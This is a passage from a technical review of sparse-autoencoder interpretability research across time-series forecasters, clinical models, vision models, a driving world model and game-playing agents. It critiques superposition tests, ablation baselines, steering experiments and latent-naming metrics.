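Suppose a layer with 32 dimensions stores 100 features, only a few of which are active at once. An SAE with 16 latents can't give each feature its own latent, but one with 128 can. Superposition therefore predicts three things:

- Larger dictionaries keep helping. If SAE reconstructions replace the layer's activations, the forecasts should get closer to the original ones even as the dictionary grows past 32 latents.
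- The added latents come alive, meaning that most of them are active on some inputs.
- Single latents matter, so removing or amplifying one changes the forecast.

These predictions are more informative when they fail than when they hold. The first two can hold without superposition. For example, the wrist angle occupies only two dimensions, but an SAE whose latents each cover part of the circle reconstructs it better as latents are added, and every latent is active at some angle. The last prediction tests whether the network uses what a latent represents, which has little to do with superposition. A layer with three features in three dimensions also changes its output when one of them is removed.

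### A forecaster with a single layer

PatchTST is a transformer that cuts each series into short overlapping patches and turns each patch into a vector, so its inputs stay continuous. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained one-layer versions on eight standard benchmarks, including electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates, with four forecast lengths each. The SAEs take as input the hidden activations of the layer's feed-forward network, which have between 32 and 256 dimensions. Their dictionaries were half, one or four times that size.

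When reconstructions replaced the activations, the average absolute difference in forecast error between the smallest and largest dictionaries was 0.214% of the original error. Counting direction, the largest dictionary's error was about 0.13 percentage points lower on average in the paper's results. Yıldırım also amplified the ten most active latents fivefold, which shifted the forecasts by 0.031 on average, in units where each series has a standard deviation of about 1.

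The added latents were mostly active. In the largest dictionary, at least 93% of latents were active in every setting except the three longer forecasts on Traffic, where 55% to 66% never activated. The paper's abstract says that large portions of the dictionaries stayed inactive, which is true only of Traffic. Yıldırım argues that activity alone proves little, because the extra latents improved the reconstructions but not the forecasts.

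The success of the smallest dictionaries is better evidence against superposition. On ETTh1, 16 latents were enough to keep the forecast error within 0.3% of the original. However, removing the feed-forward network raised the error on ETTh1 by only 1.4% to 7.0%, and the median increase over all 32 settings was 6.8%. When a component contributes so little, a larger dictionary can hardly improve the forecast.

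Electricity and Traffic provide a stronger test because removing the network raised the error by up to 131% on Electricity and up to 40% on Traffic. The largest dictionary beat the smallest in all eight settings for these datasets. The gain was small on Electricity, where the excess error at the shortest forecast length fell from 3.28% to 2.89%. On Traffic, it fell from 2.99% to 1.23% at one length. So where the network contributes substantially to the forecast, there is a weak trend consistent with superposition, although even the smallest dictionary preserved most of the network's contribution.

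It is also unclear whether amplifying latents has a small effect, because there is no comparison with other latents or random edits. For the shortest forecasts on Electricity, the shift was 0.045 and the model's average absolute error was 0.226, so the edit moved the forecasts by about a fifth of their usual error.

Other limits concern the models and the tasks. On at least half of the benchmarks, the model has 16 dimensions and takes in patches of 16 readings, so it could store each patch without compressing it, although nonlinear features of a patch could still outnumber its readings. Simple linear models also do well on these benchmarks, so the tasks may not require many features. The single-layer PatchTST nearly matched the published three-layer version on Weather and Electricity, but its error was 16% higher in one setting on ETTh2, so the deeper model may use features that the single-layer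 one lacks.

Yıldırım used one type of SAE and compared forecasts at only one sparsity setting. The SAEs read the widest part of the network, where the most dimensions are available for features. Yıldırım takes the lack of superposition there as evidence about the whole network, but the residual stream is only half as wide and could still hold more features than dimensions. The study supports the claim in its title, that a forecaster can do well on these benchmarks without superposition. It is much weaker evidence about large forecasters pretrained on many kinds of series.

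### Ablations in Chronos-T5-Large

Chronos-T5-Large is such a forecaster, with 710 million parameters. Its encoder, which reads the history, and its decoder, which produces the forecast, have 24 layers each. Mishra trained SAEs with 8,192 latents at six sites, three of them in the encoder. The comparison with synthetic signals labeled only 17.2% of the latents.

Mishra then removed latents one at a time and measured the change in CRPS, an error score for probabilistic forecasts (lower is better). All 392 removals made the forecasts worse. The table shows the results for the encoder, whose blocks are numbered 0 to 23.

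| Site | Latents active | Latents labelled | Mean rise in CRPS | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5, 64 latents ablated | 4.8% | 4.9% | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Block 11, 64 latents ablated | 23.3% | 25.8% | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Block 23, 64 latents ablated | 54.0% | 59.8% | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Block 23, 200 latents ablated | 54.0% | 59.8% | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

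Mishra concludes that the middle of the encoder matters most and specialises in detecting sudden changes, and that the last block has the richest set of concepts but depends less on any one of them. At block 11, 1,024 latents were labelled as upward level shifts and only 45 as seasonality. At block 23, seasonality was the most common label, with 1,439 latents.

The labels may be weaker evidence about the concepts at each depth than this suggests. At all three blocks, the share of labelled latents is close to the share of active ones, so the "richest" block may just be the one with the most active latents. Block 11 also had 1,024 latents for upward shifts and fewer than ten for downward shifts, which is odd because a forecasting model needs to detect both.

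These results don't establish superposition either. About 4,400 latents were active at block 23, in a layer with 1,024 dimensions, as expected under superposition, but only about 390 were active at block 5, far fewer than the layer's dimensions. The 1,439 latents for seasonality may not represent as many features, because an SAE could divide a few continuous quantities, such as the period and phase of a cycle, among that many latents. Mishra used a single dictionary size, so the results don't show whether larger dictionaries would have helped.

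### A constant offset in the ablation results

The claim that every ablation did harm depends on the baseline. Mishra inserts the decoded code after removing a latent and subtracts what the paper calls the original CRPS. If this is the score of the unedited model, as it appears to be, each measured effect has two parts:

C_ablated − C_original = (C_ablated − C_reconstruction) + (C_reconstruction − C_original)

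Here C is the CRPS, and C_reconstruction is the score after inserting the SAE's reconstruction with nothing removed. The first bracket is the effect of the latent. The second is the damage from the SAE's error, which is the same for every latent at a site. If that damage is large enough, every ablation looks harmful, even for latents that do nothing.

The sweep over 200 latents at block 23 seems to show such an offset. The rises in CRPS averaged 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. A constant offset of about 2.37 with tiny individual effects is a simpler explanation than 200 different latents being almost equally important, especially since an average latent is active at under 1% of positions (64 of 8,192).

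Removing the latents cumulatively supports the same conclusion. At block 23, CRPS was 3.59 at the start of the sequence and 3.58 after 200 removals. If the sequence starts with one latent removed, as the paper's list of steps implies, the original score was about 1.2. Removing one latent would then have raised CRPS by about 2.4, and removing 199 more would not have raised it further. In a smaller run, CRPS fell from 3.62 to 2.73 as latents were removed, and Mishra suggests this is because the last block contains features that don't suit the test data. But the larger run did not reproduce that improvement.

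This is an interpretation of the paper's tables that Mishra doesn't report, and it doesn't explain everything. Half of the ablations raised CRPS by no more than 0.95 at block 5 and 1.26 at block 11, so an offset of that size can't account for rises of 26.32 and 38.61 at those blocks. Some latents there evidently matter, but the size of their effects is uncertain. Removing 64 latents together at block 11 gave a total CRPS of 25.32, which is lower than the 38.61 rise from removing one latent alone. The runs also used only 256 windows of data, with four sampled forecasts each.

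The ranking of the blocks is also uncertain without the offsets. Block 11 has the highest mean, but block 23 has the highest median. Measuring the CRPS at each site with the unedited reconstruction inserted would resolve most of this uncertainty. Ablating random directions of the same size would show whether the effects are specific to the latents.

*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, by Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict the claim that the middle matters most. They removed whole layers from five forecasters, including Chronos, and found the middle layers the most dispensable. In one example, they removed 28% of the attention heads in TimesFM 2.5 and the feed-forward parts of two middle layers, and the forecasts kept their overall shape. Both findings could be true, because a middle layer can add little to the residual stream even though the information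 passing through it is essential. Removing a layer deletes only what that layer adds, while Mishra's edit replaces the whole stream at that point, including what earlier layers added.

### Ablation with a fair baseline

In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) compared each ablation with the SAE's unablated reconstruction. They studied a PatchTST model on three of the ETT datasets, which contain measurements from electricity transformers. Their SAE has one dictionary shared by all variables and a small private one for each. They picked latents that follow a visible property of the signal, such as its slope, and paired each with a control latent that was active about equally often but followed the property less closely.

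On three datasets, removing the selected shared latents shifted the forecasts 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times as much as removing their controls. For private latents the ratios were 2.97, 1.06 and 1.30, so on one dataset they had almost no advantage. These comparisons are better evidence that particular latents matter than positive effects reported without a baseline, but they rely on one trained SAE per dataset and 12 samples per latent. The controls matched how often the selected latents were active but not how strongly, so some selected latents may have had larger effects only because removing them changed the network's activations more.

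The result is compatible with Yıldırım's small effects, since one latent can matter twice as much as another while both matter little. The result also doesn't require superposition. Liu and Xie's SAEs were not very sparse, with about 190 to 310 active latents per token. On ETTh1, all five types of SAE reconstructed the activations of DLinear, a linear forecaster, with lower error than those of PatchTST. DLinear's activations are only weighted sums of its inputs, so a good SAE fit isn't enough to show that a network has learned rich features. Yıldırım cites related evidence that SAEs find seemingly interpretable latents even in untrained transformers.

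Liu and Xie's design also makes the latents steadier over time. On ETTh1, its codes changed between neighbouring patches at a rate of 0.073, compared with 0.181 for a standard SAE. Most of the improvement came from separating shared and private latents. The loss term that favours slow change contributed little, since removing it in a separate comparison raised the rate only from 0.086 to 0.091. The steadier latents were not consistently easier to interpret. On ETTh2, latents from a JumpReLU SAE correlated better with properties of the signal than Liu and Xie's did (0.752 against 0.571).

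### Steering a forecast

Amplifying or adding a direction is another way to test whether a forecaster uses it. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) derived directions for concepts such as trend and periodicity from pretrained forecasters and used them to steer the forecasts. They also found blocks of layers with similar activations, which fits the redundancy that Bao and colleagues describe.

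SAE latents can also serve as steering directions. The workshop paper *TimeSAE: Mechanistic Interpretability for Time-Series Foundation Models* applies an SAE to MOMENT-1-large. The paper shares a name with the method of Oublal and colleagues. About one latent in a thousand was active at a time, and the reconstruction had an R² of 0.79. Steering single latents shifted the forecasts in proportion to the strength of the edit. The paper presents this as confirmation of the linear representation hypothesis.

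But almost any direction would pass this test if the edits are small. For a smooth network f, an activation h and a direction d,

f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + αJd

where J is the matrix of the network's sensitivities at h. The forecast therefore shifts in proportion to α for a random direction as well. Evidence for a feature would have to come from the form of the shift, for example a trend latent that tilts the forecast and leaves its daily cycle alone.

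Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested how closely the forecasts of nine forecasters, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3, follow known properties of a series. They generated pairs of series that shared noise but differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend. They then measured the gain, which is the size of the forecast's change in the expected direction divided by the size of the expected change. If three forecast steps should change by −1, 0 and 1 but change by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the gain is 0.5. A change in the opposite direction gives a negative gain.

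Probes could read most of the properties almost perfectly, but the median gain was only 0.46 of what a well-informed forecaster would achieve. Three models represented the slope clearly but changed their forecasts in the wrong direction when the slope changed. Yang and colleagues then calculated an edit to each input's hidden state that should produce the correct change. The edits gave a median gain of 1.00, with an error of 6%. So the hidden states could support the right forecast, even though changing the input did not produce it.

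A compact subspace found in a steering study is not necessarily the location of a feature. Across inputs, most of the effect of these edits could be achieved within a shared subspace with a median of 16 dimensions. But when the researchers shuffled the targets, so that each edit aimed at the change expected for a different input, the subspaces were just as compact in 51 of 63 cases. The forecasts had 16 steps, so to a first approximation, no more than 16 independent directions can affect them at any one input. The compact subspace may therefore reflect the length of the forecast rather than anything the model has learned about trends or cycles.

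Steering can be useful without identifying features. *SteerCast* (2026) adds information from stored training examples to the residual stream at each step of a forecast, and reports consistent improvements for Time-MoE, Timer-XL and TimesFM.

### Latents for intensive-care records

Clinical records are a harder case, because dozens of variables arrive at irregular times. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies five networks that use 48-hour intensive care records to predict death in hospital, readmission and long stays. The records cover 28,626 stays in one database and 46,140 in another. Some of the networks sort measurements into bins, and others take the raw values.

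Each of the SAE's 1,280 latents has a small set of variables and up to four time windows in which it can be active. A latent could therefore represent low blood pressure with a high dose of medication during one part of the stay. A separate selector, trained to preserve the network's prediction, picks the latents that matter for each patient.

To test the selection, the researchers replaced the readings the method rated most important with the patient's nearest other readings of the same variable. On four of the five networks, this changed the prediction more than replacing the readings selected by any other method. The best scores were 0.086 against 0.063 on one network and 0.097 against 0.062 on another. On the fifth network, STraTS, the method scored 0.016 and the best alternative scored 0.071. The researchers attribute this to STraTS mixing information from different variables, which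 the SAE needs kept separate.

The latents were fairly reproducible, with an average decoder similarity of 0.724 between full training runs. Removing them in order of importance damaged predictions more than removing them in random order, a control the Chronos study lacks. A language model wrote labels for the latents, and four clinicians rated 30 of these labels, giving averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5.

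Such ratings show that the labels are plausible, but not that the network uses the concepts. When the researchers withheld the labels, written explanations based on latents were no longer clearly better than those based on individual readings. The time windows had little effect on the replacement test, while removing the restriction to a few variables lowered the score by 58% to 75%. The windows mainly make the latents easier to read. The design imposes them, so they are not evidence that the network divides a stay into such periods.

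### Scale, training data and layer

The PatchTST and Chronos studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because neither result rules out the other. Yıldırım compared dictionary sizes on PatchTST and found little benefit from larger ones. Mishra used one dictionary size on Chronos and tested whether single latents matter, which can be true with or without superposition.

Superposition depends on the number of features relative to the number of dimensions. A larger model can learn more features, but Chronos also has 1,024 dimensions to store them in, compared with 16 to 128 for the PatchTST models. So if Chronos does use superposition and the small PatchTST models don't, scale is a possible reason, but size alone wouldn't explain it.

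The variety of training data probably matters more. Each PatchTST model learned from one dataset, where a few daily and weekly cycles may account for most of what is predictable. Chronos learned from many kinds of series, and a feature for one kind is often irrelevant to the others, so such features could share dimensions with little interference. Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, found sparse features that match coherent temporal patterns in pretrained forecasters, according to Yıldırım in Chronos-2. They call this an initial step, and interpretable latents alone would not show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

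The training objective may matter as well. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster to predict its own future representations as well as future values. When they plotted its activations for series of rising frequency, the points formed an ordered curve even with added noise, while those of Chronos-2 broke into fragments. An SAE might need more latents for the fragments than for the curve, even if both represent the same single quantity.

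The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. Yıldırım's SAEs read the output of a nonlinearity, which has a privileged basis, while Mishra's read mostly the residual stream, which has no obvious one. Even within Chronos's encoder, the number of active latents rose more than tenfold between block 5 and block 23.

To separate these explanations, one could train the same architecture at a fixed width on one, ten and a hundred datasets, fitting the same range of dictionary sizes at the same layers each time. If variety causes superposition, the dictionary size at which forecasts stop improving should grow with the number of datasets and eventually exceed the layer's width. Known continuous quantities in the data would help distinguish superposition from tiling, because an SAE can use hundreds of latents to represent one frequency.

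## Naming visual features and checking the names

Someone still has to work out what each latent represents, whether an SAE uses one latent or hundreds for a frequency. Vision researchers have worked on this problem the longest.

Sparse dictionaries began with images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to represent natural images with only a few active elements at a time. It learned small striped filters that differ in position, orientation and scale and resemble the patterns that most strongly activate simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. The filters needed no names, because each one is itself a small picture. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as in most SAEs today.

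A unit deep inside a network has no such picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, therefore compared units with images in which regions carry labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each unit and label, the method computes

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

where one region is the part of the image that activates the unit strongly and the other is the part with the label. If the unit marks 60 pixels, the label covers 80 and 40 pixels are in both, the overlap is 40/100, or 0.4. The label with the greatest overlap becomes the unit's name.

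An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary basis, which fits the results on rotated image classifiers. But the names can only come from the list of labels. If the list has "wheel" but not "curved line", a unit that detects curved lines might be labeled a poor wheel detector.

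### Tuning curves

A tuning curve defines a feature without naming it, by showing how a unit's response changes as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves for real neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies them to units that respond to a pattern with no everyday name. These units respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, whether or not an object ends there.

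For a property θ, such as the orientation of a curved line, the tuning curve of unit k is

Tₖ(θ) = average of aₖ(x) over stimuli x with property θ

where aₖ is the unit's activation, and the stimuli vary in everything else, such as colour and size. The peak gives the preferred orientation and the width gives the tolerance. If the responses at each θ hardly differ from their average, the other properties don't matter. The curve also makes the definition testable, because it predicts the response to new stimuli.

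The best-known example is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), which studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and less as the orientation changes, and together they cover most orientations. The word "curve" fits all ten equally well, so they can be distinguished only by their tuning curves.

Cammarata and colleagues distinguish four claims people may be making when they call a neuron a curve detector. One is that curves, rather than something correlated with them, cause the response. Many of the images that most strongly activated one of these neurons showed clocks, so someone looking at them might have called it a clock detector. Tracing its activation back to the previous layer showed that the curved outlines caused the response.

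They also claim that the neuron responds to curves in general. Simple drawings of curves raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth than its average response suggests.

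The claim of purity, that the neuron has no meaningful second function, is harder to support with tuning curves because they cover only the stimuli someone thought to draw. One of the researchers therefore sorted over 800 real images by hand without seeing the activations. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The other 45% could include a substantial second function, although some of those images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed.

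The last claim is that the neurons jointly cover all orientations, but the tuning curves revealed gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported SAE latents that fill these gaps and pass the same test with the same kind of drawings. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking images, because the gaps had already implied which orientations the missing units should prefer.

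The main difficulty is knowing which property to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers found such properties by hand, including the number of people in a picture and the blur of foliage. When the property is a joint angle or the frequency of a generated series, it is known from the start, so tuning curves should suit many sensors better than they suit photographs.

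### Scoring latents by the similarity of their images

Nobody can draw stimuli for thousands of latents. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, instead measure how similar the images that activate a latent are. Their Monosemanticity Score (MS) leaves the similarity judgement to a separate, pretrained image encoder:

MS = Σ wₙₘsₙₘ / Σ wₙₘ, with wₙₘ = ãₙãₘ

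Here sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for images n and m, ã is the latent's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sums cover all pairs of different images. Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on four images. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 with the third. The weights of these three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

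The paper prints the formula with the number of pairs in the denominator instead of the total weight. In the example, that formula would give a score of 1/6, or 0.17, and adding 96 images on which the latent is inactive would reduce the score to 0.0002. The reported scores of up to 1.00 make sense only if the researchers divided by the total weight.

They trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used DINOv2 as the judge. These are the results at CLIP's last layer for Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents form nested groups that each have to reconstruct the activation:

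| Units | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE as wide as the layer | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| SAE 4 times as wide | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| SAE 16 times as wide | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| SAE 64 times as wide | 1.00 | 0.13 |

An SAE no wider than the layer still scored far above the original neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. The best score is a poor measure of the other latents, because a larger dictionary has more chances to contain one excellent latent, and a latent that is active on only two near-duplicates scores almost 1. The average score fell once the SAE was more than four to eight times as wide as the layer.

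To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed 71 people 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one unit. They asked which set's images looked more alike and focused more on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.8.

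The 79% overstates how well the score ranks ordinary latents, because the researchers spread the pairs roughly evenly over small and large differences in score. In the SAE four times as wide as the layer, scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so two randomly chosen latents would typically differ by about 0.2. For differences of about that size, people agreed with the score about two thirds of the time. The study also covered only the strongest activations, where a latent usually appears most interpretable.

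Pach and colleagues also tested latents by their effects, using LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP. They showed it a white image, set one latent to a high value and asked for a one-word description. This raised the average similarity between the word and the images that most activate the latent from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the difference between those two scores. A language model attached to a vision encoder can thus supply words for the encoder's features.

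### Dependence on the judging encoder

The monosemanticity score (MS) depends heavily on the encoder that judges similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. MS was also lowest with DINOv3 and highest with CLIP, whichever model the SAE explained. If an encoder places all images close together, even a latent that responds to unrelated images gets a high score.

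The same effect appears in the appendix of the original paper. CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. For the SAE four times as wide as the layer, the averages were 0.23 and 0.62. Dividing the SAE's gain over the neurons by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the neurons' score, gives 0.22 and 0.27 and so removes most of the difference between judges. People agreed with the two judges about equally often. Rankings within one study may therefore be reliable, but scores from studies with different judges aren't comparable.

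Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no encoder. It represents each image by the set of SAE latents the image activates, and scores a latent by how much these sets overlap among the images that activate it. If one image activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four latents, an overlap of 0.5. In SAEs on DINOv3, the score correlated with MS at over 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. But the score is computed from the same SAE it evaluates, so several near-copies of a latent in the dictionary would raise that latent's score.

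MS has nevertheless become a standard for choosing SAEs. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) used it to set the strength of an extra sparsity penalty, then checked the result against image labels. On a vision transformer trained with labels, the penalty raised the average MS from 0.35 to 0.47. The share of a latent's images that belonged to its most common class also rose, from 24% to 38%, so the improvement was not limited to the encoder's similarities.

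Comparisons between models were less consistent. The latents of CLIP (0.50) and SigLIP2 (0.59) scored higher on MS than those of the vision transformer (0.35). But the vision transformer scored highest on class purity weighted by activation strength, with 0.42 against 0.29 for CLIP and 0.36 for SigLIP2. It may have an advantage on this measure because it was trained on class labels, which the measure also uses.

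### Names from captions

None of these scores provides a name. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the automatic explanation of language-model latents to images:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of a vision model's patches.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images that activate a latent most. Give a language model the captions of five of them, with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept.
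4. Give a language model this concept and the captions of the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

The correlation is the latent's autointerpretability score. One latent got the explanation "green vegetation", with a focus on leaves, grass and plants, and scored 0.76. But one of the squares used to find that explanation showed blue sky and had an activation of 6, as high as a leaf's. The latent might instead respond to the backgrounds of bird photographs, which often contain plants. A name can therefore score high because it predicts much of the latent's activity, even if it isn't correct.

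The captions carry information about the latents, since shuffling them reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01. Model size mattered little beyond a certain point. A language model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.33, the same as one with 26 billion.

In a user study, people did the same two tasks with the images themselves. Their scores on individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak support, because the study covered only 16 people, 14 images and two latents, one for branches and one for water. Both are easy to put into words, so the study doesn't test how the method handles features that are harder to describe.

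The main experiment covered 27 SAEs across three SAE types, three vision models and three datasets. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the naming score with MS, reconstruction, sparsity and three properties of the dictionary. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and all three pairs were among sparsity and the dictionary properties. Two of these correlations had the opposite sign from what the linear representation hypothesis suggests. MS and the naming score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The researchers conclude that no single reference-free measure is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

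The conclusion may well be right, but these SAEs are a weak test of it. About half of the 12,288 latents were active on each patch in the ReLU SAEs, and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs. Both counts far exceed the 384 or 768 dimensions of the activations, so these codes were hardly sparse. The greatest similarity between two dictionary directions was also 0.2111 in all six ReLU SAEs with 768 dimensions, although they came from two vision models and three datasets, so at least some directions had presumably never moved from their random starting values.

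The MS results are also a problem, because Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed, which gives lower scores to latents that are rarely active. On DINOv2 and ImageNet, SAEs with 50%, 20% and 0.8% of latents active had MS values of 0.0059, 0.0026 and 0.0010, and naming scores of 0.28, 0.08 and 0.43. The sparsest SAE therefore had the best names but the worst MS, and the formula alone could explain its low MS. The formula could also explain why DINOv2's raw activations scored higher on MS than the SAE latents, contrary to what Pach and colleagues found for CLIP.

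### Comparing latents with human annotations

Some image collections already have labels that people agreed on. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use annotated attributes of birds and objects in everyday scenes. They treat each latent as active or inactive on an image, then compute an F1 score for its match with each attribute.

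One attribute may be spread over several latents, so the researchers also search for groups. They pick the latent that best matches the attribute, remove the images it covers, and repeat with the remaining images until F1 stops improving. Suppose four images show a striped belly, and one latent is active only on two of them and another only on the other two. Each alone has an F1 of 0.67, and together they reach 1. Larger dictionaries have more latents that could match by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

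A latent can still match "striped" because of a correlation, for example if it detects reeds and striped birds usually sit on them. The researchers therefore generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute. When a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Among the measures they compared, only the matching score and this change test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

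Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the changes, which suggests that some of their matches depend on other things that appear with an attribute in the photographs. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

If no annotated attribute describes what a latent represents, the latent is never tested, and the SAE gets no credit for it. Klotz and colleagues also reduce activations to on and off, because they regard a latent whose strength distinguishes several concepts as insufficiently disentangled. This is a poor choice for continuous quantities, since a latent whose strength increases with the brightness of a scene would be recorded the same way at dusk and at noon.

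### The cost of borrowing words

A caption can only include what the captioning model detects and can express. Suppose half of all squares contain a curved line, in eight equally common orientations, and a latent is active for exactly one of them. If a language model predicts high activation for every square captioned "curved line", the correlation with the latent's real activity is only 0.26. Adding the orientation to the captions would raise the correlation to 1, but captions rarely include it.

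Position is even harder to recover. A description of the textures and colours in a square doesn't include where the square is, so DINOv2's latents for patch position would probably score badly. Still images don't show motion at all. A low score can therefore mean that the latent is meaningless, that the caption omitted the relevant detail, or that the language model predicted badly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes.

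MS doesn't rely on words but has a similar bias. A curve detector responds to clocks, wheels and arches, and an image encoder would probably give these dissimilar embeddings, so even a perfectly pure detector might score low. Consistent with this, Pach and colleagues found that in a Matryoshka SAE trained on photographs of plants and animals, the average score rose from 0.06 in the first group of latents, which has to capture the broadest patterns, to 0.24 in the last. MS seems to measure how specific a latent is as well as whether it has a single meaning.

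This bias is serious for robots because the features they need most, such as distance, slope and direction of movement, occur with all kinds of objects.

### A scene graph instead of names

Driving depends on where things are as much as on what they are. Tao and colleagues studied three driving world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop and plan the car's movement. Instead of captions, they used scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, with their outlines and states, and records relations between them, such as "ahead of" and "in the same lane as". The researchers generated the graphs for 300 camera images using maps and existing perception models.

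Four of the eleven tasks test whether a single latent or block is active in the right part of the image, for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. Five concern relations, and two concern whether a light is red or green and whether a car is moving. The graph still relies on a short list of words, but most of the information is in the outlines and connections. These are results for four of the dictionaries, averaged over three layers of each model:

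| Dictionary | Variance explained | Locating objects (F1) | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 68.0% | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 66.8% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Standard BSF | 75.1% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Spatial BSF | 75.5% | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The Matryoshka SAE located objects much better than the TopK SAE, although it reconstructed the activations slightly worse. The relation scores hardly differ, which is unsurprising because they come from linear probes on the whole reconstruction. These scores show that the dictionaries preserve information about relations, but not that any latent or block represents "ahead of".

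The researchers designed the spatial BSF so that each block contributes to the patch where it is active and also to neighbouring patches, by an amount learned in training. In one comparison, this raised the F1 for locating roads from 0.58 to 0.65. When the researchers kept the codes fixed but scrambled which patches counted as neighbours, the F1 fell to 0.51.

So this dictionary depends on the arrangement of patches. It is less clear whether the driving model does too, because a decoder trained with real neighbours is bound to do worse with false ones. Roads are also large and connected, so spreading any rough response over adjacent patches would help to fill them in.

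The researchers used the scene graph to find blocks worth editing in two scenes where one model's plan led to a collision in simulation. One block, in layer 15, responds to the rear of cars. Strengthening one direction within it made the car slow down and avoid a truck. The other block, in layer 7, has activity that correlates with how clear the lane ahead is (0.64). Removing it also slowed the car and prevented the collision. Both edits worked with three random seeds.

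The second block's strength follows a measurable quantity, the free space ahead, which gives it something close to a tuning curve. But the edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the original activations, and the researchers found them by an exploratory search on the same scenes. Slowing down would prevent many collisions regardless of what the edit changed inside the network. Each test covered only a single four-second plan, so the model never had to respond to the consequences of its edited behaviour.

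## Features in agents that act

A game-playing agent or a robot has to respond to the results of an edit, whereas the driving model makes a single four-second plan. If a feature represents a goal and we change it, the agent should head somewhere else and still be able to find its way there.

### Game-playing agents

Researchers first tested how features affect actions in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards rather than from examples of correct actions. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, from the pixels on the screen. They split a hidden layer's activations into a few directions and found some that responded to coins, enemies or particular obstacles. When they edited the weights to remove the response to one type of obstacle, the agent failed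 at that obstacle far more often, while its other failures changed much less.

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on different numbers of levels. With more levels, the agents did better on new ones, and more of their directions had a clear meaning. The researchers suggested that interpretable features arise only if the training data are diverse enough. An agent can memorise a hundred levels, but with a hundred thousand it needs some way to recognise a saw blade wherever it appears. The evidence was a correlation in a single game. If the idea also holds for robots, those trained on a few scenes should have few features that carry over to new ones.

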